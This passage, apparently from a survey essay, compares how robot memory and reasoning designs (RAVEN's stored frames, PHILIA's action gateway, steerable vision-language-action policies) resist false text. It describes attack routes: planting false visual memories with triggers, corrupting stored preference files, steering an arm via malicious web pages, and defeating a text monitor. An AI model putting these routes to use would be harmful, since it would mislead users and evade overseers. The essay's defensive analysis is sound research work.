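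The text-free robots were also faster, making three to four decisions per second instead of about one. None of these experiments involved an attack. Removing the text when the robot runs would prevent attackers from editing it, but they might still affect what the robot learns by corrupting the reasoning in its training data.

### Pictures instead of captions

A robot's memory can also work without text. *RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that explores a building and stores each camera frame with its place, its time and an embedding that makes it searchable. To answer a question, a vision-language model searches by description, time or place and receives the matching frames themselves. The model therefore works from past observations instead of an earlier model's account of them.

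The researchers compared RAVEN with ReMEmbR, a system that stores captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions in all of these tests.

| Test | RAVEN | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots, 21 questions | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| Simulated indoor scenes, 157 questions | 80.5% | 55.0% |
| FindingDory, 5,870 questions about past activity | 35.1% | 27.2% |
| NaVQA, questions about outdoor robot journeys | 61.7% | 61.9% |

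The caption failures included both omissions and guesses. One caption described the shelves and prices in a shop's refrigerated section but left out the chicken thighs that the user wanted. Another described the outside of a house and included a guess, based on the chimney, that there was a fireplace inside. When asked to find a fireplace, the agent chose that picture.

The caption system tied RAVEN on NaVQA when it used a search model made for text. With the search model from the first two tests, it scored only 41.9%, so some of RAVEN's lead in those tests may come from poor searching and not from the captions. On FindingDory, however, changing the search model made almost no difference. The captions in the robot tests also came from GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might have left out less.

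Hu and colleagues measured accuracy without attacks, so their results do not show that RAVEN is harder to mislead. Visual memories are also vulnerable, as Bouzidi and colleagues showed with altered photographs. When the photographs accompanied a conversation about the same event, one memory system retrieved the altered record only 41.9% of the time, but a score for the quality of the assistant's answers still fell from 0.778 to 0.571. *MemVenom* (2026) plants false visual memories in web agents and uses a trigger to make the agents retrieve them. A trigger designed for one image search model also worked to some extent on others, so keeping the search model secret would offer limited protection.

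One advantage of storing frames instead of only captions is that a person or another model can look at them again when something goes wrong. This helps less if the attacker put a misleading sign in the room, because the frames will show the same sign.

### Limiting what text can trigger

Another approach is to keep the text but restrict what it can make the robot do. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes PHILIA, a system that connects an assistant based on OpenClaw to one or more robots. The assistant stores facts about its user in text files that people can read and edit. If a file records that the user prefers sugar-free drinks, the assistant can consider this when the user asks for afternoon tea.

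A stored note cannot move a motor directly. The assistant combines it with the current request and a fresh view of the scene, then sends a structured request to a *gateway*, a program that lists what a particular robot can do and accepts only requests in the right form. Before the robot moves, the system checks whether the action is authorised, whether it needs confirmation and whether the robot is ready. Readiness includes the robot's posture and whether it can locate itself on its map. Software on the robot controls the movement and runs its own safety checks. Each robot can run only one movement task at a time, and the user can stop it.

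In simplified form, the system carries out an action a only if

a ∈ C

where C is the set of actions that the robot supports and the checks currently allow. If an attacker can change the text but not C, false text can only lead to actions that are already in C. It could not make the assistant send raw motor commands, for instance.

But C may still contain many wrong actions. Suppose an attacker changes the note about drinks to list sugary ones as the user's preference. Fetching a sugary drink is a permitted action for a robot that is ready to move, so it could pass every check. The gateway has no record of the user's real preference. The user might catch the mistake by reading a confirmation prompt carefully.

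False text can also reach the model that controls the arm. PHILIA's assistant writes the instruction for that model, sometimes after searching the web, so a malicious page might influence which object the robot picks up. The memory files are another route, since Dash and colleagues corrupted the same kind of memory in OpenClaw.

The Astribot Team did not test attacks, so their results don't show how well the gateway contains deceptive text. Their main experiment used 483 ordinary messages to measure whether the assistant could tell a request for a robot from other conversation and choose the right capability. The strongest models chose correctly for 89–94% of robot requests. Two Claude models also rejected all 115 messages that did not concern a robot, although with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

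Limits of this kind matter even more for software agents, which cannot avoid text because they act by writing it. A coding agent could keep its full history instead of a summary while the history fits, but its commands would still need limits. Progent's results in the banking test suggest that those limits should come from the user's own words rather than a summary.

### Inspection against exposure

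Supervisors and attackers both depend on the link between a robot's text and its movements. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) deliberately strengthen that link in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. They expanded 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands and trained a controller to follow them. The commands range from "put the carrot in the pot" to small movements and positions in the camera image. A planning model or a person can issue them.

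This gives a person more ways to correct the robot. If it does not recognise an object's name, for example, the person can give the object's position instead. An attacker with write access could do the same. A check that matches object names would not work on a command containing only coordinates, although a check like the one for GraspVLA's boxes could still look at what is in that position.

Removing the text from a robot also removes any check that reads it, as well as this kind of correction, which helped greatly on the hardest tasks in the experiment by Zawalski and colleagues. Trinh and colleagues conclude that being able to inspect the text was the only safety benefit of written reasoning they could measure. The benefit was small in their tests because the monitor that read the text failed against an attacker who knew about it. Inspection may help more when a person has time to read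 a plan before the robot starts than when the robot rewrites its reasoning every few movements.

A rough calculation shows that the benefit of dropping the text depends on the task. It assumes that the attack has no effect on a robot without text, and that corrupted text lowers success by 20.8 points, as swapped object names did on LIBERO-Goal in the earlier four-condition experiment. LIBERO-Goal had the largest loss of the four suites, which averaged about 8 points. On the real arm, the best text-free method lowered success by 8.1 points, so dropping the text would raise average success only if attackers corrupted it in more than 39% of runs (8.1 ÷ 20.8). In simulation, where dropping the text lowered success by 0.2 points, the threshold would be about 1%.

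These figures combine results from different robots and count every failure equally. If each extra failure caused by an attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold for the real arm would fall from 39% to about 0.4% of runs. A designer might then accept more ordinary failures, such as missed carrots, to avoid rare but more harmful ones involving a knife.
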